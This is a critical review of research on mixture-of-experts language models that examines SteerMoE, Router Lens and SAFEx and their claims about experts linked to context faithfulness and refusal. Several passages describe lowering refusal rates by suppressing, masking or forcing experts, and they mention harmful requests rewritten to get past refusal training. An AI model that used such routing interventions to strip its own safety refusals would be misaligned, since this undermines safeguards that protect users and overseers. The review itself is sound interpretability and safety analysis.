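How the layer weights the remaining experts can also change the result greatly. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* reports that disabling the same set of experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite gave a perplexity of 17.21 when the layer left the remaining weights unchanged, and 258,621.64 when it rescaled them to sum to one. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, like OLMoE, was trained with weights that sum to less than one.

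SteerMoE's recomputed softmax should avoid most of this problem in OLMoE, as long as the layer then follows OLMoE's rule of not rescaling the weights. In the four-expert example, suppressing A would give B and C weights of about 0.55 and 0.27. These add up to 0.82, close to the intact layer's total of 0.80.

### The contrast with and without a document

For context faithfulness, the contrast set comes from SQuAD, a dataset of questions that people wrote about short Wikipedia passages. Each question appears in two versions, one with the passage before it and one without. Fayyaz and colleagues count expert selections only on the question's tokens, which are the same in both versions, so a difference in the counts can't come from counting different words. They interpret experts that run more with the passage as linked to using evidence, and experts that run more without it as linked to the model's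 own knowledge.

Even when the question is worded identically with and without the passage, its position in the prompt differs. It starts after the 150th token if a 150-token passage precedes it, and near the beginning if there is no passage. An expert might respond to the question's position, to the length of the text, or to the presence of any passage, even a useless one. *What Gets Activated* (2026) found that tokens at the beginning of a sentence are more likely to trigger certain experts, so position within a sentence affects routing. That result doesn't cover position in the whole text, which is what the SQuAD contrast changes.

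The passage also makes the question clearer. People wrote each SQuAD question about a particular passage, and a question such as "Who led the expedition?" hardly makes sense without it. Experts that run more often when the passage is missing may be processing a vague question rather than recalling a fact.

These texts also don't create a conflict between sources, because the passages are ordinary Wikipedia prose and usually agree with the model's memory when it knows the answer. The model might look up some of the information while it reads the question, but the counting stops before the answer begins, so the ranking omits the tokens on which the model writes its answer from the passage or from memory.

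A second comparison with an unrelated passage of the same length would help, because it would keep the question in the same place and remove only the useful information. Experts whose use differed between the relevant and unrelated passages would be better candidates for those the model uses to rely on a document, although the relevant passage would still make the question clearer.

These confounds weaken the claim that the suppressed experts are the ones that hold the model's own knowledge, but they don't invalidate a suppression result. If removing 500 experts makes a model follow its documents more closely, the removal had that effect however the researchers chose those experts.

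### Faithfulness results

Three of the tests belong to FaithEval, a faithfulness benchmark. In its Counterfactual part, the passage contains altered facts, and the model should answer from the passage anyway. In Unanswerable, the sentence with the answer is missing, and the model should reply "unanswerable", as instructed in the prompt. In Inconsistent, several documents contradict each other, and the model should point out the conflict.

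CF-TriviaQA and MQuAKE also use false facts. Each item in MQuAKE is a single counterfactual sentence followed by a question. MCTest, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, is the off-target measure. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the intervention.

| Model | Suppressed | Forced on | Inconsistent | Unanswerable | Counterfactual | CF-TriviaQA | MQuAKE | MCTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
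| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 500 of 6,144 | 0 | 28 → 45 | 47 → 59 | 52 → 57 | 81 → 85 | 81 → 97 | 95 → 95 |
| OLMoE | 50 of 1,024 | 0 | 40 → 45 | 26 → 38 | 68 → 70 | 82 → 82 | 97 → 94 | 84 → 83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 of 4,608 | 5 | 74 → 88 | 37 → 43 | 35 → 42 | 52 → 64 | 83 → 97 | 95 → 98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50 of 768 | 10 | 78 → 80 | 28 → 24 | 42 → 51 | 64 → 72 | 75 → 91 | 96 → 92 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 75 of 512 | 10 | 21 → 19 | 29 → 39 | 56 → 64 | 78 → 82 | 39 → 60 | 98 → 95 |
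| Mixtral-8x7B | 100 of 256 | 10 | 52 → 55 | 49 → 28 | 64 → 68 | 71 → 79 | 47 → 74 | 95 → 88 |

Fayyaz and colleagues used suppression alone only on Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE. In the other four models, they also forced 5 or 10 experts to activate, and the figures don't separate the effect of suppression from the effect of activation.

The Qwen3 results are the paper's best evidence that suppressing experts can change faithfulness. All five scores rose, by 4 to 17 points, and MCTest stayed at 95%. The intervention was large. Each token normally uses 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 in all. If the 500 suppressed experts were normally selected about as often as the average expert, the model would have to replace about 31 of those 384 on a typical token.

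Suppressing experts improved OLMoE by 12 points at recognising unanswerable questions and by 5 at spotting contradictions. But it made almost no difference on average in the three tests where the document conflicts with what the model learned, with changes of +2, 0 and −3 points. These three tests match the definition of context faithfulness most closely, so OLMoE's results are weaker than they first look. OLMoE already scored 97% on MQuAKE, which left little room to improve, but it had plenty of room on the Counterfactual test. On a strict reading, then, the evidence that suppression alone makes models prefer the document over their memory comes from one model.

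The headline gain of 27 points appears to be Mixtral on MQuAKE, where accuracy rose from 47% to 74%. This is a poor example of ablation because Fayyaz and colleagues suppressed 100 of Mixtral's 256 layer-expert pairs, or 39%, and also forced on 10 others. Mixtral runs only two experts per layer, so each forced expert took about half of the gating weight in its layer on every token. Mixtral's score on unanswerable questions fell by 21 points, and its MCTest score fell by 7. Its average gain over the five faithfulness tests was 4.2 points, lower than that of any other model except OLMoE.

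Mixtral's drop in score on unanswerable questions is hard to reconcile with the idea that it came to rely on its documents more faithfully, because a more faithful model should notice more often that the answer is missing. The intervention may have made Mixtral more likely to take an answer from the nearby text, whether or not it was correct. That would help on MQuAKE, where the single sentence before the question contains the expected answer, and hurt when the passage contains none. GPT-OSS-20B shows a milder version of the same pattern, gaining 16 points on MQuAKE and losing 4 on unanswerable questions. However, both scores rose in Qwen3 and Phi-3.5-MoE, so this can't be the full explanation.

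Even for Qwen3, the scores fit more than one explanation of what the suppressed experts did. They may have helped the model recall facts that contradicted a document, roughly as Fayyaz and colleagues propose. Or suppressing them may have damaged the model's recall in general, so that it could rely only on the document. Asking the same questions without a document would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still answered that Apple developed the iPod, but answered "Google" when given a document naming Google as the developer, its recall would be intact and suppression would have changed which source it used.

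MCTest can't settle this because each question comes with the short story it is about, so a model could lose a lot of factual knowledge and still do well. The test does show that Qwen3 could still read a text and choose the right option, which rules out wholesale damage.

SteerMoE has no random-expert control for faithfulness. The comparison with log-odds partly makes up for this, since it shows that suppressing any 500 experts in Qwen3 is not enough to raise the MQuAKE score. But log-odds tends to select rarely used experts, and suppressing those changes little of the model's computation. The experts chosen by risk difference may have had more effect simply because they run more often. Suppressing random experts matched for layer and frequency of use would test this directly.

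The number of changed experts also differs from model to model. Fayyaz and colleagues describe choosing this number as a trade-off between inducing the behaviour and preserving general performance, with MCTest as one of the checks. If they chose it using the same tests they report, the gains will be somewhat overstated.

### The contrast between refusing and complying

For refusal, Fayyaz and colleagues take harmful requests and their harmful answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers that people have labelled for harm. They compare each pair with the same request followed by a stock refusal, and count how often the model selects each expert on the tokens of the reply.

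Keeping the request the same controls for its topic, but the two replies differ in almost every other way. The refusals come from a list of twelve sentences, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." Nine decline the request, and the other three only call it dangerous, illegal or unethical. Adding more requests to the contrast set only repeats these sentences, so an expert that handles apologies, the word "can't" or short formal sentences will get a large positive risk difference whether or not it has any part in the decision to refuse.

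The token-level results suggest that wording strongly affects which experts activate. In Qwen3, the token "Sorry" activates 45 of the 50 experts most strongly linked to safe replies. Fayyaz and colleagues present this as a sign that the experts are interpretable, since the "safe" experts activate on safe-sounding tokens. But the result could also mean that many of these experts respond to apologetic wording rather than to safety.

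The size of the risk differences is also consistent with this. In GPT-OSS-20B, they reach about 0.2 in the document contrast, which compares identical words, and about 0.6 in the refusal contrast, which compares different words. Vocabulary could account for much of that gap.

The contrast can also miss experts that help the model decide to refuse. A token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The request is identical on both sides of the contrast, so the routing on its tokens is too. The model picks the first word of its reply from the vector at the last token before the reply. Whatever happens there, including any choice between "I'm sorry" and a helpful opening, is the same on both sides and can't contribute to the risk difference. The contrast can find experts that run once a refusal is under way, but an expert that helps start one will appear on the list only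 if it also behaves differently later.

The later tokens are still relevant. A model can begin with an apology and then comply, so continuing a refusal may require separate computation. But the researchers supplied the texts rather than having the model generate them, so an expert may simply be processing the words it was given.

Better texts could separate apologetic wording from refusal. One set might contain harmless apologies, such as telling a customer that a shop is closed on Mondays, and another might contain refusals without an apology. An apology expert would run more on the first set, and an expert involved in refusing would run more on the second. An even easier check would be to leave out "Sorry" and similar tokens and rank the experts again.

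### Refusal results

Fayyaz and colleagues produced every increase in safety by forcing experts on, between 5 and 20 depending on the model, without suppressing any. The increases are therefore not ablation results. They help show whether activating these experts is enough to produce more refusals, but not whether the intact model needs them to refuse.

The safety scores also had little room to improve. Each score is the share of responses that Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier from Meta, labelled safe. Across six models and four sets of harmful prompts, 17 of the 24 baseline scores were already 98% or higher.

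The gain of 20 points comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B on a test that wraps harmful requests in a role-play prompt, where safe responses rose from 7% to 27%. The test has only 60 prompts, so this amounts to about 12 additional safe responses. Mixtral started with lower scores, and its results are more informative because all four went up:

| Test | Mixtral before | Mixtral with forced experts |
|---|---|---|
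| Role-play test | 12% | 17% |
| TDC2023 Red Teaming | 74% | 77% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 66% | 80% |
| AdvBench | 82% | 86% |

Even these gains may reflect the wording confound. If forcing an expert makes apologetic phrases more likely, the model may begin with "I'm sorry" and then continue with the refusal that usually follows. The expert would then cause a refusal without playing any part in recognising harm.

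Fayyaz and colleagues also gave the models 100 harmless instructions with misleading verbs, such as "How to capture precious moments?", and every model complied with all of them in every condition. This counts against the crudest version of this explanation, in which the forced experts make the models refuse every request. The forced experts could still have made refusal slightly more likely on all requests, which would change the response only when the model was already close to refusing. These instructions are too clearly harmless to reveal such a shift.

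The fluency check is also narrow. Another language model, Google's Gemma-3-27B-it, rated replies to harmless prompts from 1 to 5 for grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure. It was told to ignore factual accuracy and whether the reply did what the user asked. The scores stayed between 96% and 100%, so the replies remained fluent under the interventions, but a model that could no longer do arithmetic could have scored just as well.

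In the opposite direction, changing the experts alone reduced safe responses most in Mixtral, where forced activation lowered them by 41 points. The falls were smaller in the other five models, where the changes relied entirely or mostly on suppressing experts.

For that second direction, the conference version of the paper adds a control with randomly chosen experts. It covers only GPT-OSS-120B, with 50 prompts and three random draws. Both the random sets and experts from the bottom of the ranking left the share of safe responses at 100%. This suggests that not every disturbance of the router affects refusal, but the control is incomplete because the random sets did not match the selected experts in layer or frequency of use.

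The result for the selected experts also equals one the paper reports elsewhere for a condition that changed more than the experts. The comparison with the random sets is fair if those sets had the same additional change. Otherwise, it exaggerates how much the choice of experts matters.

The safety experiments show that changing the routing can alter how often a model refuses. Fayyaz and colleagues go further, arguing that the router treats safety as a separate task and assigns it a sparse subnetwork of experts. The experiments don't establish this, because an expert can affect refusal while also serving many other purposes, which neither the fluency score nor the harmless instructions would reveal.

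The paper also reports that the experts with the largest risk differences cluster in the middle layers for both safety and faithfulness, and suggests that these traits form there. Because this is only an association, the researchers would have to intervene on equally large sets of experts in the early, middle and late layers and compare the effects to show that the middle layers matter more.

### The same method applied to reasoning

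*Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026), which shares two authors with SteerMoE, later applied the method with better controls to different behaviours, in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A language model labelled each sentence or clause of the reasoning as one of six behaviours: planning, execution (deriving a new result), restatement, fact, reflection (checking earlier work) or conclusion. The researchers then computed each expert's risk difference, this time by comparing how often it ran during one behaviour with how often it ran over the whole dataset.

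They tested more carefully whether the experts were merely responding to opening phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me". They selected ten experts for a behaviour on one dataset, then used those experts' activity to identify the same behaviour in another. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a passage with the behaviour ranks above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The average AUC was 0.77, and it was still about 0.73 after they dropped the first five tokens of each passage. Opening phrases therefore explain only a small part of the association, though wording later in the passage could still contribute.

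Wang and colleagues also chose which experts to change, and how many, on separate development problems before running the final tests. Across four models and four benchmarks, the chosen interventions shortened the output in all 16 cases, by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points. Random sets of experts of the same size made the output longer in 14 of 16 cases and often reduced accuracy. This is much better evidence that the choice of experts matters than anything in the original SteerMoE experiments, even though the random sets matched the chosen ones only in size.

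Suppressing reflection experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output 5% longer on 100 mathematics problems, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to reduce needless checking. The model expressed fewer doubts but kept checking its work. Suppressing execution experts made the output 52% longer. Only suppressing planning experts shortened it, by 22%.

Suppressing the experts that run most during planning didn't stop the model from planning, but these experts evidently influence which plan it makes. Wang and colleagues went back to 314 points in the reasoning of a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where it had already reached an answer and was about to begin another stage. From each point they generated the next stretch of text twice with the same random seed, once with normal routing and once with the planning experts suppressed. With normal routing, 23 of the next plans opened a new line of attack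 and 23 wrapped up, while with suppression 11 opened something new and 68 wrapped up. If the researchers had looked only at the shorter output, they could easily have concluded that they had removed planning.

The same caution applies to an expert that runs most during refusals. Suppressing it may change how often the model refuses by changing something other than its ability to refuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such associations don't establish what an expert causally controls.

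They also tested where in the text suppression has its effect. On 100 mathematics problems, they split each chain of reasoning by Qwen3.6 just after its first answer and suppressed the planning experts on only one side of the split. Suppressing them before the first answer changed little, and the model reached that answer after 422 tokens instead of 441. Suppressing them afterwards produced the full reduction in tokens and raised accuracy from 84% to 97%.

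SteerMoE suppresses the same experts while the model reads the request and while it writes the reply, so a similar split would be useful for refusal. If suppressing an expert has an effect only after the first words of the reply, that expert probably doesn't detect harmful requests. It might instead help the model continue a refusal it has already begun.

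## Router Lens: experts that help a model use its context

SteerMoE relies on the router's choices in the finished model. Bai and colleagues distrust those choices because of load balancing, so their method, Router Lens, first retrains the router on questions about documents and then counts which experts it selects.

The retrained models score far better on such questions, and switching off the listed experts lowers their scores sharply. But both results come from models that the search has already changed, so the original models may work differently.

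### Does load balancing hide the right experts?

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs one per token. Expert A would be the best choice for 600 of 1,000 tokens, but training pushes the router to give each expert about 250. At least 350 of the tokens that suit A then go to other experts, and all four experts look equally useful if we count how often each is selected.

Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that routers pass over better experts. They took correct maths solutions written by the models and, for each token, compared the set of experts that the last layer's router chose with 32 sampled sets of the same size. On the hardest tokens, where the sampled sets gave the right next token an average probability of 50% or less, the best set gave it a higher probability than the router's set did, by 20.8 percentage points in OLMoE and 24.9 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The router's set was the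 best of the 33 on 6.4% of these tokens in OLMoE and 0.6% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while a random pick would be best on about 3%. Some of the gap comes from hindsight, since the best of 33 sets will usually beat any one set chosen in advance.

Yoon and colleagues, though, mainly blame the training loss, not load balancing. The loss scores only the route a token took. Balancing helps a little because it makes the router try more experts, but it carries no information about which experts would have suited a particular token. If this is right, selection counts would be unreliable even in a model trained without balancing. Hu, Zhai and colleagues make a related claim in *Awakening Dormant Experts*. They argue that routers favour frequent patterns and give low scores to the experts that hold rare knowledge.

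On the other hand, the original router shows considerable specialisation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, looked at the six most-used experts per layer in DeepSeek-V2-Lite on tasks such as mathematics, legal judgments and translation from Cherokee. Two samples from the same task shared nearly all six, while samples from different tasks shared almost none. But these tasks differ a lot in vocabulary, and expert use may differ less between answering from a document and answering from memory. Bai and colleagues' worry is therefore reasonable for context faithfulness, but it needs its own evidence.

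### Retraining only the router

In Router Lens, the researchers first train the model on questions with documents and reference answers, changing only the routers' weights. They then run the tuned model over the training texts and count which experts it selects.

For each text, they take the share of tokens on which an expert runs and divide it by $k$, the number of experts that run per token. The average over all texts is the context-dependence ratio:

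$$r_{\ell,i} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{c_{\ell,i,j}}{k \, L_j}$$

Here $M$ is the number of texts, $L_j$ is the number of tokens in text $j$, and $c_{\ell,i,j}$ is the number of those tokens on which expert $i$ in layer $\ell$ runs. The ratios in a layer add up to 1. If OLMoE used all its experts equally, each would have a ratio of 1/64, or about 0.016. An expert that runs on half of all tokens has a ratio of 0.5/8, or about 0.063. Bai and colleagues call the experts with the highest ratios in each layer "context-faithful experts". They usually select as many experts per layer as the model runs per token, which is 8 of 64 in OLMoE.

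Wang and colleagues had already used the same formula, under the name "token selection ratio", with the original router. Router Lens adds the tuned router.

SteerMoE subtracts an expert's use without the passage from its use with the passage. The context-dependence ratio, despite its name, doesn't compare texts that need a document with texts that don't, so an expert that handles punctuation, or the instructions that open every prompt, can score as highly as one that finds the answer in a document.

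### Better reading or shorter answers?

Bai and colleagues tested four models, and the table gives the models' scores on two of the datasets before and after router tuning. SQuAD is the set of questions that SteerMoE used for its document contrast. NQ-Swap takes real search questions and replaces the answer in the document with a false one, so the model has to go against what it learned in training to answer from the document. MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B is an open model that runs two of its eight experts in each layer.

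| Model | SQuAD, exact match | SQuAD, F1 | NQ-Swap, exact match | NQ-Swap, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 26.6 → 80.5 | 49.4 → 88.1 | 28.1 → 76.4 | 40.5 → 77.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 25.2 → 83.6 | 48.6 → 91.1 | 27.4 → 82.2 | 38.0 → 84.3 |
| MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B | 45.8 → 80.5 | 65.1 → 89.0 | 42.8 → 71.7 | 50.5 → 74.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 21.1 → 49.6 | 43.5 → 63.2 | 16.3 → 64.1 | 29.9 → 67.1 |

These are large gains for a change that leaves every expert as it was. Router tuning on NQ-Swap also did little harm to scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where OLMoE fell from 50.5 to 48.0 and MiniCPM from 55.7 to 55.5.

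Exact match counts a reply as correct only if it is the reference answer and nothing else. If the document gives a date of 1964 and the model replies "It was released in 1964", the reply follows the document but scores zero. The instruction in the prompt was to "output the correct answer", but it didn't specify a bare name or date, and chat models tend to answer in sentences. Training on short reference answers would teach them to give only the answer.

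F1 is more forgiving. It combines the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference answer ($P$) with the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply ($R$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The reply about 1964 has $P = 1/5$ and $R = 1$, so its F1 is 0.33. OLMoE's F1 on NQ-Swap rose by 37.3 points, compared with 48.3 for exact match, so the gain is smaller under the more forgiving measure. But F1 still gives a low score to a correct answer written as a full sentence, so part of its rise could also come from a change in format.

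Before tuning, 71.9% of OLMoE's replies on NQ-Swap were not exact matches. Those replies must have averaged an F1 of about 17 for the overall F1 to be 40.5. A ten-word reply containing the right one-word answer would score 18, so the model could have been nearly always right but wordy, or usually wrong.

Other results suggest that format accounts for a good part of the gain:

- In three of the four models, exact match rose more on SQuAD than on NQ-Swap. SQuAD passages usually agree with what the model knows, so overcoming its memory can't explain a gain of 53.9 points in OLMoE.
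- On Gigaword, a summarisation test, router tuning raised MiniCPM's BLEU score from 1.8 to 11.6 while its METEOR score slipped from 35.6 to 34.8. BLEU punishes extra words, and METEOR gives more credit for covering the reference summary. That is the pattern to expect if the model mainly learned to write less.
- In the SteerMoE tests, OLMoE scored 97% on MQuAKE without any intervention, where each question follows a single false sentence. It can evidently use a document in simple cases, although the two papers' prompts and scoring may differ.

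The last comparison also bears on CounterFact, which Bai and colleagues included to check that the gains didn't come from better reasoning. Its questions are simple, and the answer is in a counterfactual context. Router tuning raised exact match from 24.1 to 100 in OLMoE and from 37.0 to 99.8 in MiniCPM. Better reasoning is unlikely to explain these gains. Likely explanations, at least in part, are that the tuned models learned to give only the answer and that they learned to always copy the name in the context.

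Router tuning probably improves faithfulness too. Bai and colleagues compared their results with methods that do not change OLMoE's weights. A prompt encouraging faithfulness raised exact match on NQ-Swap from 28.1 to 46.1, and context-aware decoding, which favours words that the document makes more likely, raised it to 55.9. Neither method trains the model to give short answers, so the untuned model must have been answering from memory on a fair number of questions. Context-aware decoding alone achieved more than half of the gain from router tuning, which suggests that the model could already do much of this with its original router.

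Scoring the untuned model's replies for meaning would largely settle the question. Bai and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge OLMoE's answers, but only for versions whose experts they had retrained.

Router tuning also raised OLMoE's score from 56.6 to 89.0 on MemoTrap, a task with no document that tests whether a model repeats text memorised in training. Bai and colleagues present this as a sign that Router Lens is useful beyond context faithfulness. But if the procedure improves whatever task it trains on, an expert may be on the list because it helps with the training task in some way other than using a document.

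### The masking test

To test whether the listed experts matter, Bai and colleagues set their gating weights to zero in the tuned models and ran NQ-Swap again. They report that exact match fell by 73.2% in OLMoE and 44.2% in MiniCPM. Masking the same number of experts favoured by the original router caused smaller declines. The percentages could mean points or proportions of the tuned score:

| Exact match on NQ-Swap | OLMoE | MiniCPM |
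|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 28.1 | 42.8 |
| Tuned model | 76.4 | 71.7 |
| Tuned and masked, if the fall is in points | 3.2 | 27.5 |
| Tuned and masked, if the fall is a proportion | 20.5 | 40.0 |

On either reading, both masked models score lower than they did before tuning. If the experts supplied only the faithfulness that tuning added, masking them should have returned the models to roughly their untuned scores. MiniCPM comes close to this if the fall is a proportion, scoring 40.0 when masked and 42.8 before tuning. With 1,000 test questions, chance could explain that difference. OLMoE falls well below its untuned score on either reading, which suggests that masking caused general damage.

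That damage would be unsurprising, because setting a gating weight to zero brings in no substitute expert, so the layer's output shrinks. If the researchers masked as many experts per layer as the model runs per token, they removed at least an eighth of all expert outputs in OLMoE and at least a quarter in MiniCPM. Those fractions assume perfectly even routing, and they are minimums because the masked experts were by definition the ones used most. If both of a MiniCPM token's experts were masked, the token would get nothing from that layer's experts.

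Masking could also have pushed OLMoE below its untuned score by removing all its use of documents while leaving the rest of the model intact. NQ-Swap counts the remembered answer as wrong, so a model that ignores the document and answers perfectly from memory scores close to zero. More true, remembered answers in the masked model's replies would point to a loss of context faithfulness, while broken sentences would point to damage. Testing the masked model on an off-target measure such as MMLU would also help, but the paper gives MMLU scores only for unmasked models.

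The comparison with the original experts can't distinguish between these explanations, because the tuned router has learned to use those experts less. Suppose the eight listed experts in a layer receive 50% of the tuned router's selections, and the eight that the original router favoured now receive 20%. Masking the listed experts would then remove two and a half times as many expert outputs as masking the other eight. This would do more harm even if all 64 experts were equally good at everything.

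To control for how often experts run, the researchers could mask a larger set of other experts whose combined use equals that of the eight most-used experts, since no other eight in the layer run as often. They could also tune a second router on short-answer questions without documents and use the same method to list the experts it uses most. Experts on both lists might handle the short-answer format. Those only on the first list would be better candidates for context faithfulness, and masking them should hurt answers from documents more than answers from memory.

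### Changes inside the tuned model

Bai and colleagues also looked at where the model directs its attention. At the last token of the prompt, they added up the attention that goes to the document, averaged over all heads, and compared the tuned model with the untuned one. For layer $\ell$, with $\alpha$ standing for that total, the gain on each question is

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{tuned}}^{(\ell)} - \alpha_{\text{untuned}}^{(\ell)}}{\alpha_{\text{untuned}}^{(\ell)}}$$

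and they average it over the test questions. They did the same for attention to the answer's own tokens within the document. Both gains were positive in the middle and deep layers on NQ-Swap. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model "thinks twice", first scanning the whole document and then concentrating on the crucial words.

Experts affect attention indirectly, by changing each token's vector, which later attention steps respond to. An expert can help a model use a document this way, but measuring attention at the last token of the prompt can mislead. A tuned model that has learned to reply "1964" must have found the date by that token, while a model that is going to write "It was released in 1964" can look for it four words later. The tuned model would then pay more attention to the answer at the last prompt token even if both models used the document equally well.

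A third measure has the same problem. The researchers converted each layer's vector at the last prompt token into word probabilities and found that the correct answer became more probable in the deep layers after tuning. This would also happen if the model had simply stopped opening its replies with "It was". Measuring attention and probability just before the answer appears, wherever that is in the reply, would avoid the problem.

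Bai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the gain in attention to the answer and exact match. Teaching the model to answer immediately would raise both, so the correlation doesn't establish that the added attention causes the improvement. Restoring the untuned attention pattern inside the tuned model, as in the mediation tests on GPT-2, would show how much of the improvement depends on the change in attention.

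Retraining the router of a single early layer substantially improved OLMoE, but MiniCPM barely improved until the routers of several layers were retrained together. The OLMoE result makes the expert lists harder to interpret, because an expert in an early layer could help mainly by changing the routing in later layers.

#### Separate patterns for each dataset

Bai and colleagues tested whether all the datasets rely on the same experts by recording how often each listed expert ran on 1,000 examples per dataset and plotting the results in two dimensions. The datasets formed clearly separate clusters in both OLMoE and MiniCPM. This is evidence against the idea that a fixed group of experts switches on whenever there is a document to use.

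It fits better with the small, specific jobs that Herbst and colleagues found, or with the finding by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Specialization through Collaboration*, that experts work in groups spanning several layers. But the clusters might not reflect the use of context. HotpotQA, one of the datasets, requires the model to combine several paragraphs, while ConfiQA's documents have names swapped along a chain of facts, so a router could separate the texts by length and style. The original router may well separate them too, since DeepSeek-V2-Lite's separated the tasks that Wang and colleagues studied. Plotting the original router's choices would show how much of the separation comes from tuning.

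A router tuned on one dataset also improved scores on the others without further training, so some of what it learned must be general. That could be faithfulness to the context, the answer format, or both, because all five datasets use the same prompt and expect a short answer.

### Fine-tuning the listed experts

In context-faithful expert fine-tuning (CEFT), Bai and colleagues train only the listed experts. In OLMoE this means training 0.5 billion parameters instead of 6.9 billion. Across four models and five datasets, CEFT had a higher exact-match score than full fine-tuning in 17 of 20 cases, with one tie. It also did less harm to general knowledge. After training on NQ-Swap, OLMoE's MMLU score fell from 50.5 to 43.6 with CEFT and to 32.1 with full fine-tuning.

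The comparison with ESFT, Wang and colleagues' method, is more useful for the argument about load balancing because ESFT picks its experts with the original router. CEFT also scored higher than ESFT in 17 of 20 comparisons, but its average advantage over all 20 was only about 0.8 points. On NQ-Swap in OLMoE, ESFT was slightly ahead, at 91.4 against 90.5. If the original router's counts were badly misleading, the average gap should have been larger. Even this small advantage may not come from choosing better experts. The published CEFT procedure has no step that restores the original router before the experts are trained, so the gain could come from the altered router instead.

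Choosing the right experts may not matter much for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues ran a control that the CEFT experiments lack, fine-tuning the same number of random experts instead of the selected ones. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuning the selected experts raised the average score over eight tests from 33.6 to 49.4. Fine-tuning random experts raised it to 46.6, more than four-fifths of the gain. Most of the difference came from Cherokee translation, where random experts did 13.5 points worse. So a good result after fine-tuning some experts is weak evidence that the model relied on them beforehand.

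### From the tuned model to the original

The experiments show that OLMoE and MiniCPM, once tuned, depend heavily on the experts their new routers select most. It is unclear whether these experts contribute specifically to context faithfulness, because the masking test did not measure effects on other abilities and the control experts ran less often than the experts being tested.

Router tuning left the experts unchanged, so the original models already contained the parts needed for much higher scores on these tests. This doesn't show that particular experts would have helped if the original router had selected them. Tuning also changes the gating weights of experts that the router would have selected anyway, and it can create combinations of experts that never occurred in the original model. Keeping the original selections but weighting them with the tuned router's scores would show how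 much of the gain depends on selecting different experts.

The experiments also don't show which experts the original model uses when it follows a document. A direct test would suppress the listed experts in the untuned model and compare the effect with suppressing random sets of experts, matched for layer and for how often the original router uses them. If suppressing the listed experts did more damage to answers from documents than suppressing the random sets, but no more damage to answers from memory, that would show that the listed experts already helped the model use documents before tuning.

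If suppressing the experts had no effect, they might still be able to help the model use a document, because suppressing an expert that the original router rarely selects changes almost nothing. A better test in that case would be to force the untuned model to use the listed experts and see whether it follows documents more often, scoring its replies by meaning so that a full sentence counts as much as a bare name.

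## SAFEx: masking experts linked to refusal

In *SAFEx*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested refusal in four chat models without retraining them. They masked 2 to 12 layer-expert pairs in each model so that the router could not select them. Refusals of plainly worded harmful requests fell by about 20 percentage points in every model. SteerMoE's increases in safety all came from forcing experts to activate. The SAFEx researchers only masked experts, so their result bears directly on whether the models rely on those experts to refuse.

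The role of the masked experts is less clear. Lai and colleagues describe them as controlling refusal, but their selection method would also pick out experts that handle plainly worded prompts of any kind.

### Three groups of prompts

To choose experts, SAFEx starts with three groups of prompts. The plain group contains harmful requests from existing benchmarks, sampled evenly across categories such as fraud and illegal activity. The disguised group contains the same requests, rewritten to get past a model's refusal training. The benign group contains harmless requests from two datasets for testing content moderation.

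Each disguised request has a plain counterpart with the same aim, so those two groups cover roughly the same subjects. The benign requests are not paired with harmful ones, and may differ from them in topic, length and style as well as in harm.

For each group, Lai and colleagues compute the share of tokens on which each expert runs. In one place they say they count tokens in both the prompt and the reply, and in another they say they count only the reply. In both cases the model writes its own replies, so the counts, unlike SteerMoE's, don't depend on a dozen stock refusals. But a model's own refusals may be almost as repetitive, so an expert for apologetic wording could still rank high.

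### What repeated sampling corrects

A 1% test would produce about 61 false positives in Qwen3-30B-A3B. One remedy is to divide the 1% by the 6,144 pairs, which gives a stricter threshold of about 0.00016% for each pair. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 1%, but it also misses many real differences.

Lai and colleagues instead adapt stability selection, a method that the statisticians Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann published in 2010 for finding relevant variables among many irrelevant ones. They draw $K$ samples of prompts from a group, rank the experts by how often they run in each sample, and keep only the experts that make the top $N$ every time:

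$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{top}} = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \text{Top-}N\big(p(e \mid X^{(k)})\big)$$

Here $X^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th sample and $p(e \mid X^{(k)})$ is the share of its tokens on which expert $e$ runs.

If the rankings were pure noise and $N$ were 200, an expert would have a 3.3% chance of making any one list. Of the 6,144 experts, about 6.5 on average would make two independent lists, and only 0.2 would make three. An expert that ranks highly because of a few odd prompts is therefore unlikely to make every list.

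However, the samples all come from the same pool. If they share prompts, their rankings will agree partly for that reason. And if the harmful requests in the pool are longer than the benign ones, or use more legal vocabulary, every sample will have the same bias. An expert for legal vocabulary would then rank high every time, and repeated sampling would confirm that the association is real without showing whether the expert has anything to do with refusal.

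Lai and colleagues mask the experts that are on the plain group's list but not on the disguised group's. To qualify, an expert has to make the top $N$ in every plain sample but only has to miss it in one disguised sample. The procedure can therefore mask experts that also run often on nearly all the disguised requests.

Take an expert that the router uses equally on both kinds of request, and suppose it makes the top $N$ with probability $q$ in each sample. If the samples are independent, the probability that the method wrongly classes it as special to plain requests is

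$$q^K \left(1 - q^K\right)$$

With $q = 0.5$, this falls from 25% for one sample to 0.1% for ten, but with $q = 0.9$ it rises from 9% to 23%. Repeated sampling removes erratic experts but makes experts that usually rank just inside the cut-off more likely to end up in the wrong group.

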